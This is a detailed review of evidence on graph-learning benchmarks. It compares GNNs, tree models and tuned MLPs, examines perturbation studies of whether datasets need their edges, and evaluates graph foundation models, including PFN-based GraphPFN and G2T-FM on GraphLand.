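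Retuning also weakens the case for attention a little. On H&M categories, the best GCN rose to 70.0 and the best attention-based GNN to 73.5, which halved the gap between them. GAT still had the best average rank of any GNN, but a version of the GCN came second, and a GCN was the best GNN on four of the ten datasets.

### Whether the type of feature explains the results

GraphLand has no text-based datasets, so its results alone cannot establish that tree models do well because the features are tabular. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 methods on ten graphs, some with text-based features and some with tabular ones. The tasks were to detect fraud and other anomalies, such as illicit payments and overdue loans. Its tree models, XGB-Graph and RF-Graph, use each node's own features and those gathered from its neighbours. In most cases, more than two rounds of gathering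 did not help. When settings were tuned by random search, one of these two models had the highest average precision on six of the ten datasets.

Trees with aggregation led on five of the seven datasets with mixed columns but only one of the three with text-based features. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dimensions of a text representation are closely correlated, so a network benefits from using all of them at once, while a single tree uses only a few. They also plotted the models' decisions on two datasets and found that trees could isolate scattered groups of anomalies that GNNs missed because their decision boundaries were smoother.

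Three text-based datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and the margins vary. On the questions dataset, a specialised GNN beat XGB-Graph by only 0.4 points. On YelpChi, a graph of reviews with mixed columns, XGB-Graph scored 91.1 and the best GNN 61.5, but XGBoost reached 84.0 without the edges, so most of that gap came from the trees. Tuning helped some GNNs much more than it helped trees, raising GraphSAGE's average score by 10.4 points and XGB-Graph's by 1.3. A wider hyperparameter search might have narrowed the gap here too.

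Ivanov and Prokhorenkova's earlier results include clear exceptions to a rule that trees suit tables and GNNs suit text. Two of their datasets, SLAP and DBLP, have sparse word lists as features, much like Cora's. LightGBM, which used no edges, classified 96 per cent of nodes correctly on SLAP and 91 per cent on DBLP, while GAT classified 80 per cent correctly on both. On ogbn-arxiv, whose features are averaged word vectors, GAT reached 70 per cent and LightGBM 51. A neural network without edges reached only 50 per cent, so the word vectors were no harder for LightGBM than for that network, and most of GAT's lead probably came from the citations.

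## Whether a dataset needs its graph

LightGBM beat GAT on SLAP and DBLP without using the edges, and some researchers argue that datasets like these cannot measure progress in graph learning at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. Progress in graph learning means making better use of edges.
2. Better use of edges raises a score only if the edges carry information about the labels.
3. Even then, the score rises only if the node features don't already supply that information.

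If the edges are uninformative or redundant, a higher score must come from something else, such as better use of the features, more careful tuning or luck. Kipf and Welling expected the GCN to be especially powerful where the edges hold information that the features lack, and gave citations between documents as an example.

The second premise should require only that edges be informative together with the features, not necessarily on their own, as the minesweeper dataset shows.

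The third premise is the hardest to check. The ideal test would compare the best possible predictions from the features alone and from the features and edges, but nobody can calculate either. Researchers compare trained models instead, so the answer depends on the models, the features and the number of labels.

### Cora with more labels and better text

Edges can make up for missing labels, even where the words would be enough for a model with thousands of labels. Cora seems to need its graph because, with 20 labelled papers per class, Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% accuracy and their MLP 55.1%. But so few labels particularly handicap an MLP, which learns nothing useful about a word that appears in none of the 140 training papers. A GCN also takes in the words of nearby papers in the graph.

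The table shows the GCN's lead, in percentage points, over a model that uses only the features. The first column comes from Kipf and Welling's comparison with an MLP, and the second from Huang and colleagues' comparison with a linear model.

| Dataset | 20 labels per class | 60% of papers labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.4 | 11.9 |
| CiteSeer | 23.8 | 3.4 |
| PubMed | 7.6 | 1.0 |

The two experiments differ in more than the number of labels, but the lead shrank on all three networks. At the higher label rate, citations still clearly help on Cora but hardly help on PubMed.

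In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Curves of GNNs vs MLP vs Tikhonov*, Radoi (2026) varied the number of labels within one experiment and measured macro F1. The GNN was ChebNet, a forerunner of the GCN. On PubMed, the GNN and the MLP both approached 0.84 as labels increased, which agrees with the table. On Cora, with 160 labels per class, the GNN scored 0.756 and the MLP 0.547. The size of that gap is doubtful because both networks were probably poorly trained. With five labels per class, they scored about 0.12, no better than guessing among seven classes.

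Better text features might also replace the citations, since a language model can use a whole abstract, whereas Cora's features record only which words occur. On graphs with text attached to every node, *PromptGNN-sim* (2026) reports that GAT beat an MLP by 85.8 to 74.2 on Cora, but the MLP won by 79.2 to 74.5 on CiteSeer and by 88.1 to 80.9 on PubMed. But GAT's PubMed score is suspiciously low, because Huang and colleagues' GCN reached 88.1 there with plain word features.

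Other evidence on text is mixed, and none of it shows that better text makes Cora's citations redundant. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) replaced the standard features with representations from language models and found no significant improvement for GraphSAGE. *Semantic Refinement with LLMs for Graph Representations* (2025) reports that enriching the text with language models helped a GCN, a GAT and an MLP on Cora and PubMed. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) reports that language models that do the classifying themselves often need little beyond the node's own text. But it also found that an unordered collection of the neighbours' descriptions worked surprisingly well, so the choice of neighbours can still matter when the finer structure does not.

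### A carefully tuned MLP

Katsman, Lou and Gilbert argue in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024; journal version 2026) that badly tuned MLPs have hidden how little the graph contributes in many datasets. They tuned an MLP by automated search on the three citation networks and the four graphs that Shchur and colleagues introduced. They averaged five runs and took the competing scores from earlier papers. The table shows six of the seven datasets.

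| Dataset | Earlier MLP | Tuned MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 69.6 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9 | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| PubMed | 74.2 | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Cora | 61.6 | 69.4 | 81.3 |

They conclude that the graph helps substantially on Cora and CiteSeer but adds little on the other five datasets. The second claim is too strong for some of the five. The best graph methods in their comparison beat the tuned MLP by almost 8 points on Amazon Photo, where they scored 95.8, and by more than 4 points on PubMed, where they scored 91.4.

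A more serious problem is that Katsman and colleagues don't state how many labels they trained their MLP on. The GCN's 78.8 on PubMed is typical of the standard split, which has 60 training labels. The tuned MLP's 86.8 is 15 points above Kipf and Welling's MLP on that split, but almost equal to the 87.1 that Huang and colleagues' linear model reached with 60 per cent of the papers labelled. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra labels that the GCN in the table didn't have.

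Their feature study is better evidence, because they tuned both the MLP and the GCN themselves. They kept each graph intact and gave the models a growing share of its features. With 100 of the 767 features of Amazon Computers, the GCN scored above 85 per cent and led the MLP by more than 30 points. With all 767, it led by less than 6. On PubMed the gap closed, and on Coauthor CS the MLP overtook the GCN once both had 5,000 features. On Cora the GCN kept a lead of 15 to 20 points with more than 600 features.

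The edges of Amazon Computers are thus informative, but the full set of words already contains most of their information. Whoever selects the features partly decides whether a dataset needs its graph, and could make Amazon Computers a harder test of graph learning by deleting words.

Katsman and colleagues say the gaps shrink because the features "leak" the graph's structure. Their experiment doesn't establish this kind of leakage, which is different from class names appearing among a paper's words. Words that identify a product's category would close the gap even if they revealed nothing else about which products customers buy together. Trying to predict the edges from the features would test the explanation more directly.

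They recommend Cora as a better benchmark, along with three graphs from Twitch and Facebook on which a GCN beat a tuned MLP by 25 to 40 points of ROC-AUC. But the task on those three is to predict whether two nodes are linked, so the edges are both the input and the answer, which gives a graph method an obvious advantage. The result doesn't show that the same graphs would help predict a property of a node.

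### The best published MLP

Ritzert made a broader comparison using his collection of published scores. For each paper and dataset, he checked whether the best non-MLP score was significantly better or worse than the best MLP score in the collection. He found no benefit from graph methods on Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin, Actor, PubMed, Coauthor CS or Coauthor Physics. On Cornell, the MLP beat every other method in 57.3 per cent of papers. He advises against using datasets like these to track progress in graph learning.

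The MLP score can come from any year, so a 2019 GNN may lose to a better-tuned MLP from 2025. Ritzert defends this choice on the grounds that MLPs are an established baseline. The comparison is reasonable for judging whether the dataset needs its graph, but it doesn't show that the earlier researchers overlooked a better result.

Comparing models trained under different set-ups is a bigger concern. An MLP trained on 60 per cent of PubMed can score about 87, which beats most GNNs trained on 60 papers. Some such mismatches may remain in the collection. Ritzert's list of doubtful datasets overlaps with that of Katsman and colleagues, and both lists may partly reflect MLPs that had more training labels than the GNNs.

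### Perturbing the edges and the features

Comparing a GNN with an MLP amounts to deleting the edges and measuring how much performance drops. In *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022) extended this to 13 perturbations, six to the features and seven to the edges. Each removes or isolates one kind of information.

| Part changed | Perturbation | Number |
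|---|---|---|
| Features | Give every node the same constant | 1 |
| Features | Replace the features with the node's degree | 1 |
| Features | Replace the features with a random number | 1 |
| Features | Keep only the part of the features that varies slowly, moderately or quickly between neighbours | 3 |
| Edges | Delete all edges | 1 |
| Edges | Connect every pair of nodes | 1 |
| Edges | Randomly rewire half of the edges, keeping each node's degree | 1 |
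| Edges | Cut the graph into pieces that extend one, two or three steps from a random node | 3 |
| Edges | Repeatedly cut the graph where few edges join its denser parts | 1 |

They trained a five-layer GCN on the original dataset and on each perturbed version, then divided each perturbed ROC-AUC by the original one. If the GCN scores 90 on the original and 81 without edges, the ratio for deleting edges is 90 per cent. The ratios for all the perturbations form the dataset's sensitivity profile. They then clustered datasets with similar profiles.

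The study covers 49 datasets. In 25 of them, the model classifies nodes of a single large graph. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues did not test connecting every pair of nodes or cutting between dense parts on these 25, because both would have taken too much computation. None of the 25 depended heavily on its edges. Removing them hurt the GCN most on the image-sharing network Flickr, where it still kept 92 per cent of its original score. When the graphs were split into pieces that extended three steps, the GCN kept 99 per cent on average.

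The 25 datasets fell into three groups. In the first, which contains mostly non-homophilous graphs such as Actor and Wisconsin, removing the node features hurt performance, and using node degrees instead didn't make up for the loss. In the second, which includes citation networks, node degrees recovered much of the loss. In the third, which includes the Amazon graphs, the GCN did nearly as well with either the features or the edges removed, which suggests that each can substitute for the other.

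These results seem to conflict with the GCN's large lead on Cora partly because of how they are measured. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a model's scores for each follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If ROC-AUC falls from 97 to 90, the model keeps 93 per cent of its original score, but its share of wrong predictions rises from about 9 to 18 per cent. Measuring the percentage kept also hides losses when the original score is poor. Guessing gives 50, so a model that scores 54 with the edges can do no better than guessing without them and still keep 93 per cent of its score. A dataset can therefore be classed as "insensitive" even when its edges are useful.

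Liu, Cantürk and colleagues recommend a varied set of datasets for node classification, and don't propose dropping those that seem not to need their graphs. Their set consists of Wisconsin, Actor, Chameleon, Wiki-CS, Flickr, Squirrel, a Twitch graph and a GitHub graph. Four of these eight come from the old non-homophilous benchmark, and a year later Platonov and colleagues found the duplicates in Squirrel and Chameleon. A sensitivity profile can show that two datasets behave differently, but not whether either is sound.

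### RINGS

*No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbations to judge the quality of datasets. Its framework, RINGS, tests whether a dataset's edges and features (its two "modes") both matter for the task and whether they contain different information.

The first test is performance separability. Coupette and colleagues tuned a GCN, GAT and GIN on the original data and on five altered versions. Three versions change the edges, by removing them all, connecting every pair of nodes or placing edges at random. The other two change the features, by giving each node a unique code or random values. They then ran the best of the three models 100 times on each version and tested whether the scores differed significantly between versions. If performance on the original data is no better than on a version with altered edges, they conclude that the edges contain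 no relevant information beyond what the features provide.

The second test, mode complementarity, uses neither labels nor a trained model. It compares two sets of distances between nodes, one from the edges and one from the features. The distance in features is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The distance in the graph depends on how similarly something would spread along the edges from each of the two nodes. After dividing each set by its largest distance, complementarity is

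γ = average over all pairs i, j of |D_S(i, j) − D_F(i, j)|

where D_S is the distance in the graph and D_F the distance in the features. Take three nodes A, B and C. If the graph distances for AB, BC and AC are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the feature distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the differences are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and γ is 0.33. A value of 0 means that the two modes arrange the nodes identically.

Coupette and colleagues also measure each mode's diversity. If m is the average scaled distance in that mode, diversity is 1 − |1 − 2m|. It is 0 when all nodes coincide or when all are equally far apart, since the distances then don't distinguish any pair from another. In the example, the average graph distance is 0.67, so the diversity of the edges is also 0.67.

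They applied the framework to 13 datasets for classifying whole graphs, including molecules, proteins, collaborations and online discussions.

| Verdict | Datasets | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | MolHIV, NCI1, Peptides-func | Edges and features are varied, and the task uses both or nearly so |
| Realign | AIDS, DD, MUTAG, Reddit-B, Reddit-M | The data is varied enough, but the task doesn't make good use of it |
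| Drop | Enzymes, Proteins | Both tests give poor results |
| Drop | COLLAB, IMDB-B, IMDB-M | The edges and features show too little variety |

Realigning a dataset means keeping the data but finding a better task or way of representing it. On DD, a set of proteins, models did significantly better with random edges than with the real ones. On Enzymes, they did better with no edges.

RINGS does not evaluate Cora, because Coupette and colleagues left node-level tasks to future work. Their complementarity measure may also need changes before it suits such tasks. In a homophilous graph, averaging over neighbours improves accuracy because the edges and features tend to agree, so a dataset could have low complementarity even if its edges help a great deal. High complementarity proves little either, since random features would also disagree with the edges.

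The two perturbation studies agree on some datasets but not others. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues include NCI1, DD and COLLAB in their recommended set for tasks with many graphs, whereas Coupette and colleagues would keep NCI1, realign DD and drop COLLAB. Liu's group wanted a varied collection, while Coupette's wanted each dataset to be good in itself.

The result also depends on how the graph is perturbed. On Reddit-B, where the task is to tell question-and-answer forums from discussion forums, Liu, Cantürk and colleagues found that deleting all edges caused a drastic fall in performance. Coupette and colleagues also found deletion harmful, but random edges gave better ROC-AUC scores than the real ones. A model may benefit from having edges even when they join nodes at random.

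### When the model is at fault

In all of these tests, a weak model can make a useful graph look uninformative. *When Are Graph Neural Networks Better than Structure-Agnostic Methods?* examined two-layer GNNs and found that their built-in assumptions can impair learning on some graph structures. On roman-empire, for example, Luan and colleagues' plain GCN lost to an MLP, but Platonov and colleagues' modified GAT easily beat a network without edges. Better results with the edges are therefore good evidence that they help, but a lack of improvement in one model is much weaker evidence that they can't.

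Trying more models reduces this risk. Liu, Cantürk and colleagues repeated their analysis of the multi-graph datasets with five other GNNs, and the profiles from every pair of models correlated above 0.9. But all six models pass messages between neighbours, so they may have the same weaknesses. Coupette and colleagues also tested only this kind of architecture, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

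A dataset can also need its edges without needing a GNN. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz calculate the mean, sum, maximum and standard deviation of the features at each hop before training, then give the results to an MLP. With two hops, each Cora paper has nine times as many features, 12,897 in all. This method rivalled tuned GNNs on 12 of 14 datasets, including Cora, and fell clearly behind only on minesweeper and roman-empire. GraphLand's gains from simple neighbour columns also suggest that edges can help without a GNN. Showing that learned message passing helps therefore requires a GNN that beats this kind of baseline as well as an ordinary MLP.

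Datasets that fail every such test may still be useful for checking robustness. Someone with a new graph rarely knows in advance whether its edges will help, and would want a model that does no worse than an MLP if the edges don't help. Coauthor CS could test this, since Katsman and colleagues' GCN did worse than their MLP there once both had enough features. The useful score would then be how far a GNN falls below an MLP tuned on the same split, with full marks for matching it.

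## Graph foundation models and the claim to work on any graph

Every GNN described so far is trained from scratch on each new graph. A graph foundation model (GFM) is instead meant to be pretrained once, then applied to new graphs with little or no further training. In a survey of the field, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present GFMs as extending the "one-model-fits-all" ambition behind large language models to graphs.

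For node property prediction, the claim is that one pretrained model predicts well on graphs whose domain, features and labels are all new to it. Moving from Cora to PubMed barely tests this, because in both cases the model predicts a paper's subject from its words and citations. Moving from Cora to a road network is a real test, because the features are now lengths and coordinates instead of words, and the model has to predict a speed instead of one of seven subjects.

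The claim also varies in strength. The stronger version relies on in-context learning, where the model's weights stay fixed and it receives the new graph's labelled nodes as part of its input. The weaker version allows fine-tuning, where the model trains further on those nodes before making predictions.

Platonov and colleagues, who re-evaluated nine GFMs in June 2026, consider the term poorly defined. Some models called GFMs work only on molecules, and others only on knowledge graphs or roads. The researchers ask developers to state which graphs and tasks a model is for.

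### Making features and labels fit

Developers of GFMs have dealt with differences in features between graphs in four main ways, each of which fails on some graphs.

Models for text-attributed graphs use a language model to put features in a shared space, so they have no good way to handle tabular features such as counts, prices and browser types.

AnyGraph, GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM instead use methods such as principal component analysis to compress each graph's features to the same number of columns, but a column still doesn't mean the same thing in every graph. In principal component analysis, the first column is the combination of the original features that varies most across the nodes, and even its sign is arbitrary, so a high value could mean a long road in one city and a short road in another.

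OpenGraph adds edges between nodes with similar features and then discards the features. This works with any table of features, but it loses the values. It would link long roads to each other and short roads to each other, but keep no record of which roads are long. On GraphLand's smaller road network, an MLP using only the features came within 5 points of the best GNN, so discarding them would hurt predictions.

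GraphFM trains a new input layer for each dataset, so it can accept any columns. But it has to train on each dataset before making its first prediction there, which rules out in-context learning. The new layer must also learn what each column means from the new graph's labels, and pretraining was in large part meant to reduce the need for that.

Labels cause a similar problem. OpenGraph and AnyGraph add a virtual node for each class and predict which of these an unlabelled node should link to. This method cannot predict numbers such as speeds or prices, because they have no classes to link to. A new output layer for each dataset can predict them, but it again requires training.

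### Tests on text, and what language models may have read

Wang and colleagues give OFA (One for All) as an example of a general-purpose model. It works on eight text-attributed graphs drawn from citation networks, Wikipedia, knowledge graphs and molecules. These domains are far more varied than Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, but every node, even in the molecules, has a text description, and the same encoder processes all of them. Results on the eight graphs can therefore support a claim about new domains, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of feature.

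Bazhenov and colleagues cite OFA, ZeroG and UniGraph as examples of graph foundation models tested only on text-attributed graphs. They say that the graphs in such tests are mostly citation networks, but give no count. The title of the UniGraph paper restricts its claim to text-attributed graphs, so its tests match its stated scope.

Another weakness of tests on text is that the test papers may have been in the language model's training data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, argue that training on a benchmark's test set inflates a model's scores, and that nobody knows how common this is because it is hard to measure. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes training text that contains only the test inputs from training text that also contains the answers.

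For citation networks, it matters whether a language model was trained on only the papers' text or on their labels too. Abstracts are public, so its training data probably included many of them, but this alone may not be a large advantage, because a GCN on Cora also uses the words of the test papers during training. Training on the labels would be more serious. PubMed's classes come from its papers' medical subject terms, and ogbn-arxiv's are the subject categories shown on each preprint's page, so a language model's training data could easily have included text and labels together.

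There seems to be no direct evidence that this happened with Cora, CiteSeer or PubMed, and no estimate of its effect on scores. One could test for it by comparing a model's accuracy on papers published before and after its training data ends, but these three networks contain only old papers.

### Four models on GraphLand

Bazhenov and colleagues looked for GFMs that accept arbitrary node features and found only six. Two of these, OpenGraph and AnyGraph, had public weights, and the team repeated the pretraining of two more, TS-GNN and GCOPE. The published code for these four models does not support regression, which ruled out seven of GraphLand's fourteen datasets.

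The table shows results on five of the other seven datasets, with labels for a tenth of the nodes. GCOPE was fine-tuned, and the other three used in-context learning. Scores are accuracy for the first two datasets and average precision for the rest.

| Model | H&M category | Pokec region | Toloka bans | Fraudulent reviewers | Explicit art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every node | 19.5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
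| MLP | 37.7 | 4.9 | 41.2 | 71.3 | 35.1 |
| OpenGraph | 9.5 | 1.7 | 40.5 | 58.4 | 15.7 |
| AnyGraph | 15.5 | 24.7 | 31.3 | 64.4 | 13.1 |
| TS-GNN | 20.1 | Out of memory | 38.5 | 43.5 | 20.4 |
| GCOPE | 19.5 | Out of time | 28.7 | 67.4 | 16.1 |
| Weakest GNN | 56.8 | 35.0 | 51.3 | 77.0 | 42.7 |
| Best GNN | 69.2 | 46.5 | 54.5 | 77.8 | 46.6 |

On H&M categories, the four GFMs scored between 9.5 and 20.1 per cent, while the GNNs scored between 56.8 and 69.2. Always guessing the most common category gives 19.5. Every GFM also scored below the MLP on every dataset in the table except Pokec, so they used the features poorly as well as the edges.

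AnyGraph's result on Pokec is the exception, with five times the MLP's accuracy. Friends on Pokec mostly live in the same region, and the node features contain little information about which region that is. A model that can follow homophilous edges therefore has an advantage on this task, as it does on citation networks.

More labels hardly helped AnyGraph or TS-GNN, so a shortage of examples was evidently not what limited their accuracy. When the share of labelled nodes rose from a tenth to half, AnyGraph's accuracy on H&M categories went from 15.5 to 15.7 per cent and TS-GNN's fell to 15.5, while the best GNN's rose from 69.2 to 79.3.

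### How a prior-data fitted network predicts

Developers of models for ordinary tables face the same mismatch of columns, and they have had more success with prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method has these steps:

1. Write a program that generates random datasets. The distribution of datasets it produces is called the prior.
2. Generate a dataset and divide its rows into a context, which keeps its labels, and a query, which does not.
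3. Have the network read both parts and predict the query labels in a single pass.
4. Adjust the weights so that the true labels become more probable, then repeat with new datasets, usually for millions of them.
5. To use the finished network, supply the labelled rows of a real dataset as the context and the unlabelled ones as the query. The weights no longer change.

*Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of −log q(y | x, D). Here q is the probability that the network gives to the true label y of a query row x after reading the context D. Minimising it brings q close to

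p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where φ is the rule that generated the dataset. The formula averages the predictions of all possible rules, weighting each by how probable it is given the context.

Suppose the prior contains only two rules, equally common. Under the first, 90 per cent of long roads are fast, and under the second, 50 per cent are. The context has three long roads, all fast. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the first rule and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second, so the first rule now has a probability of 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85. The chance that the next long road is fast is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, about 84 per cent. A trained PFN predicts about 84 per cent without calculating this explicitly, because the next long road was fast about that often in the generated datasets with such a context.

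The example also shows how a PFN can fail. If most long roads in a real city are slow, neither rule fits, and no number of examples will bring the prediction below 50 per cent. A useful prior has to include patterns close to those in real data.

PFNs for tables can handle new columns because their weights don't depend on what any column means. LimiX, a recent example, has a separate representation for each pair of features in each row. Some layers exchange information between the pairs in one row, and others between rows for the same pair. The network infers from the labelled rows whether a column helps predict the label and in which direction. The rows to be predicted use information from the labelled rows but not from one another.

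### From tables to graphs

The simplest way to use such a model on a graph is to turn the graph into a table. *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* (2025) does this with G2T-FM. The method adds summaries of neighbours' features to each node's own features, much like the columns that helped LightGBM, along with measures of the node's position in the graph, such as PageRank. It then drops the edges and gives the table to an unchanged tabular model. TAG (Hayler and colleagues, 2025) works similarly but adds different columns. It also combines the tabular model's predictions with those of simple linear models fitted to the new graph. Both methods lose any information about the graph that the added columns leave out.

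Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues (2025) kept the edges in *GraphPFN*. They added an attention layer to each block of LimiX, through which each node exchanges information with its direct neighbours. They froze the original weights and trained only the new layers, on 1.6 million generated graphs. This took about 36 hours on eight graphics cards.

Their generator builds each graph from several stochastic block models, the kind of random graph used in GraphWorld. It overlays one more block model so that the clusters overlap, then adds nodes with few links, which tend to connect to nodes that already have many. It passes random numbers through a randomly built neural network and uses some of the network's internal values as features and another as the label. For each dataset, the generator draws a probability p between 0 and 1 that any given value depends on the node's neighbours. Whatever p is,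 the generator has a 50 per cent chance of adding each node's degree to the random inputs and a separate 50 per cent chance of adding its PageRank. The edges affect the features and labels unless p is 0 and the generator adds neither measure, and their influence grows with p. The model therefore trains on some datasets where the graph helps predict the labels and some where it doesn't.

The pretraining appears to matter. When Eremeev and colleagues replaced the trained graph layers with random ones and fine-tuned the model as before, its performance dropped substantially.

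### The 2026 re-evaluation

Platonov and colleagues compared nine GFMs with the eight retuned GNNs described earlier, using the same ten GraphLand datasets. Three of the GFMs, G2T-FM, TAG and GraphPFN, belong to the PFN family. The other six were OpenGraph, AnyGraph, TS-GNN, GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM. For fine-tuned GFMs, they tuned only the learning rate, trying ten values. G2T-FM used LimiX as its tabular model.

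| Task | Best GNN | Best GFM outside the PFN family | G2T-FM, in context | GraphPFN, in context | GraphPFN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M category | 73.5 | 20.1 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Toloka bans | 58.9 | 40.4 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| Fraudulent reviewers | 78.5 | 66.1 | 79.0 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Explicit art | 49.4 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| H&M price | 75.4 | – | 76.1 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
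| Click-through rate | 32.4 | – | 32.7 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Speed, smaller road network | 60.2 | – | 65.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| Speed, larger road network | 55.3 | – | 56.6 | 58.5 | 64.1 |
| Twitch views | 78.0 | – | 71.3 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| Art platform views | 58.9 | – | 61.6 | 62.8 | 65.4 |

The models outside the PFN family lost to every GNN on every dataset they could handle. Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten datasets, beating the best GNN by 1.0 to 8.8 points. Picking the best of eight GNNs after the test favours the GNNs, which makes GraphPFN's lead more convincing.

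Without any training on the new graph, GraphPFN and G2T-FM each still beat the best GNN on seven of the ten datasets. The claim in this strong form fails most clearly on H&M categories, where GraphPFN trailed by 18 points. The dataset's 21 classes may be the reason. According to Eremeev and colleagues, tabular foundation models often support at most ten classes directly. They can handle more by splitting a task into several with fewer classes and combining the answers.

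GraphPFN's largest lead came on the larger road network, which has neither the dense clusters nor the hubs of the generated graphs used to pretrain it. The handling of numerical columns it inherits from LimiX may explain much of that lead. Fine-tuned G2T-FM, which had no pretraining on graphs, also beat the best GNN on that network, by 6.9 points.

The comparison left out gradient-boosted trees, but Eremeev and colleagues had included LightGBM in their own tests, with added columns describing each node's neighbours. Fine-tuned GraphPFN beat LightGBM on all eight GraphLand datasets they used, by 2.4 points when predicting fraudulent reviewers and by almost 19 when predicting Twitch views.

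### The cost of a prediction

A tuned GNN labels a whole graph in one quick pass. The PFN models read all or part of the labelled data each time they make predictions, and by default G2T-FM and GraphPFN average the results of ten passes. The table gives the time for one complete set of predictions on the same type of graphics card.

| Dataset | GNNs | GraphPFN | G2T-FM | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
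| Toloka bans | 0.04–0.07 seconds | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| Fraudulent reviewers | 0.13–1.19 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Larger road network | 0.02–0.13 seconds | 59 seconds | 7.9 minutes | – |
| H&M price | 0.05–2.11 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | – |

With a single pass, GraphPFN and G2T-FM take a tenth of the time and lose little accuracy. Platonov and colleagues tried this on eight datasets, where fine-tuned GraphPFN lost at most 1.3 points and still beat the best GNN on each. A single pass would cut the time for detecting fraudulent reviewers to about 9 seconds, which is still too slow for a service that has to judge each review as it arrives.

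PFN models can take less time to develop. Tuning a GNN for Toloka bans took from two hours to almost two days, depending on the model, while choosing a learning rate for GraphPFN took 40 minutes. In-context learning needs no tuning. Memory is a greater constraint. Fine-tuning GraphPFN on the larger road network took 145 gigabytes, spread over several graphics cards, while the GNNs needed between 2 and 17.

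Platonov and colleagues write that they excluded GraphLand's four largest datasets because none of the graph foundation models could work at that size. But AnyGraph had produced scores on three of the four in the original GraphLand tests, although only its Pokec result was any good.

### Who ran the tests

The re-evaluation's four authors all helped create GraphPFN and G2T-FM, and three of them created GraphLand. On the eight datasets that the re-evaluation shares with the GraphPFN paper, GraphPFN's scores and standard deviations are identical to the second decimal place, so they apparently come from the same runs. The re-evaluation therefore adds stronger GNNs and two more datasets, but it does not replicate the GraphPFN results.

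The overlap could also have affected the model's design. Eremeev and colleagues designed their generator after examining graphs from common benchmarks, and they recorded test scores on several GraphLand datasets every 100 steps of pretraining. They say they used these scores only to analyse training afterwards. Even so, people who know a benchmark well may unintentionally make choices that suit it.

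The team retuned the GNNs at length, which made them harder for its own model to beat. The best GNN score on H&M prices rose from 72.1 in the GraphPFN paper to 75.4. TAG, which comes from a different group, also beat the best GNN on three of the four classification datasets when it used LimiX. So the advantage of the PFN family over GNNs on this suite does not depend only on models that the evaluators built.

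*LoGIC* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the GraphPFN paper, has since repeated part of the work. It ran GraphPFN in context on two GraphLand datasets and obtained 51.86 on explicit art (published score 51.79) and 64.86 on the smaller road network (published score 64.85). It did not repeat the fine-tuned results, on which the clean sweep depends, and it copied its GNN scores from an earlier paper by the GraphPFN team.

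Their main aim was to reduce memory use by giving the model only some of the labelled nodes, for example those closest to the query nodes in the graph. On the explicit art task, this cut GraphPFN's memory use from 19.6 to 8.2 gigabytes with no loss of precision. It also made Pokec's 1.6 million users manageable. Using a tabular model and 4,096 labelled users at a time, they predicted the region correctly for 36.3 per cent of a sample of users, compared with 8.6 per cent when they picked the labelled users at random. GraphLand's GNNs had scored between 35.0 and 46.5 per cent on Pokec, though on a different set of test users.

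Most of the evidence for PFN-based models now comes from one suite, GraphLand, and the re-evaluation used only its random split with few labels. These studies did not test GraphPFN on the temporal and inductive splits, which badly hurt GNN performance on Pokec and H&M categories. The main results from outside GraphLand are in the GraphPFN paper, which covers five older datasets. Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on three of them and fine-tuned G2T-FM on the other two.

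One of the five is PubMed, with labels for a tenth of the papers. GraphPFN scored 90.5 per cent there, the GNNs between 84.8 and 86.0, and the six GFMs outside the PFN family between 64.4 and 79.4. Those six trailed ordinary GNNs even on a standard citation network, so GraphLand's unusual features cannot be the only reason for their poor results.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about older models in *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models*. They tested eight GFMs, none of them PFNs, on 33 datasets from seven areas, and found that the best ones usually beat a GCN and a GAT. The eight included SAMGPT, GCOPE and MDGFM, which did very badly on GraphLand. Some members of the team had also developed SAMGPT.

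Much of the disagreement probably comes from the number of labels. Yu and colleagues gave each model one or five labelled examples per class, too few to train a GNN well, so pretraining can help more. The scores are also low and variable. With one label per class on PubMed, the GCN scored 48.6 per cent and the best GFM 53.6, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 points. On T-Finance, a fraud dataset with two classes, the best GFM reached 63 per cent, but the GCN scored 42, worse than random guessing, so beating it is weak evidence that a model is useful.

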